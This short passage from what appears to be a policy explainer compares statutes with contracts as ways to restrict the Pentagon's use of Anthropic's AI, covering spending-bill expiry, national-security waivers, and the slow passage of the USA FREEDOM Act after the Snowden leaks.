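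A statute is much more stable than a contract, which the two parties can agree to change at any time without telling anyone else. Repealing a statute requires another act of Congress, usually with public votes. But some restrictions in annual spending bills expire after a year unless lawmakers renew them. Congress also often lets an official waive a restriction for national security, and a broad waiver could give the Pentagon most of the freedom it wanted from Anthropic. In wartime, a president might claim that Congress cannot tell him how to use weapons on the battlefield.

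The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, something no software company's contract could have done. But Congress passed it two years after Snowden's leak and long after the collection had begun.
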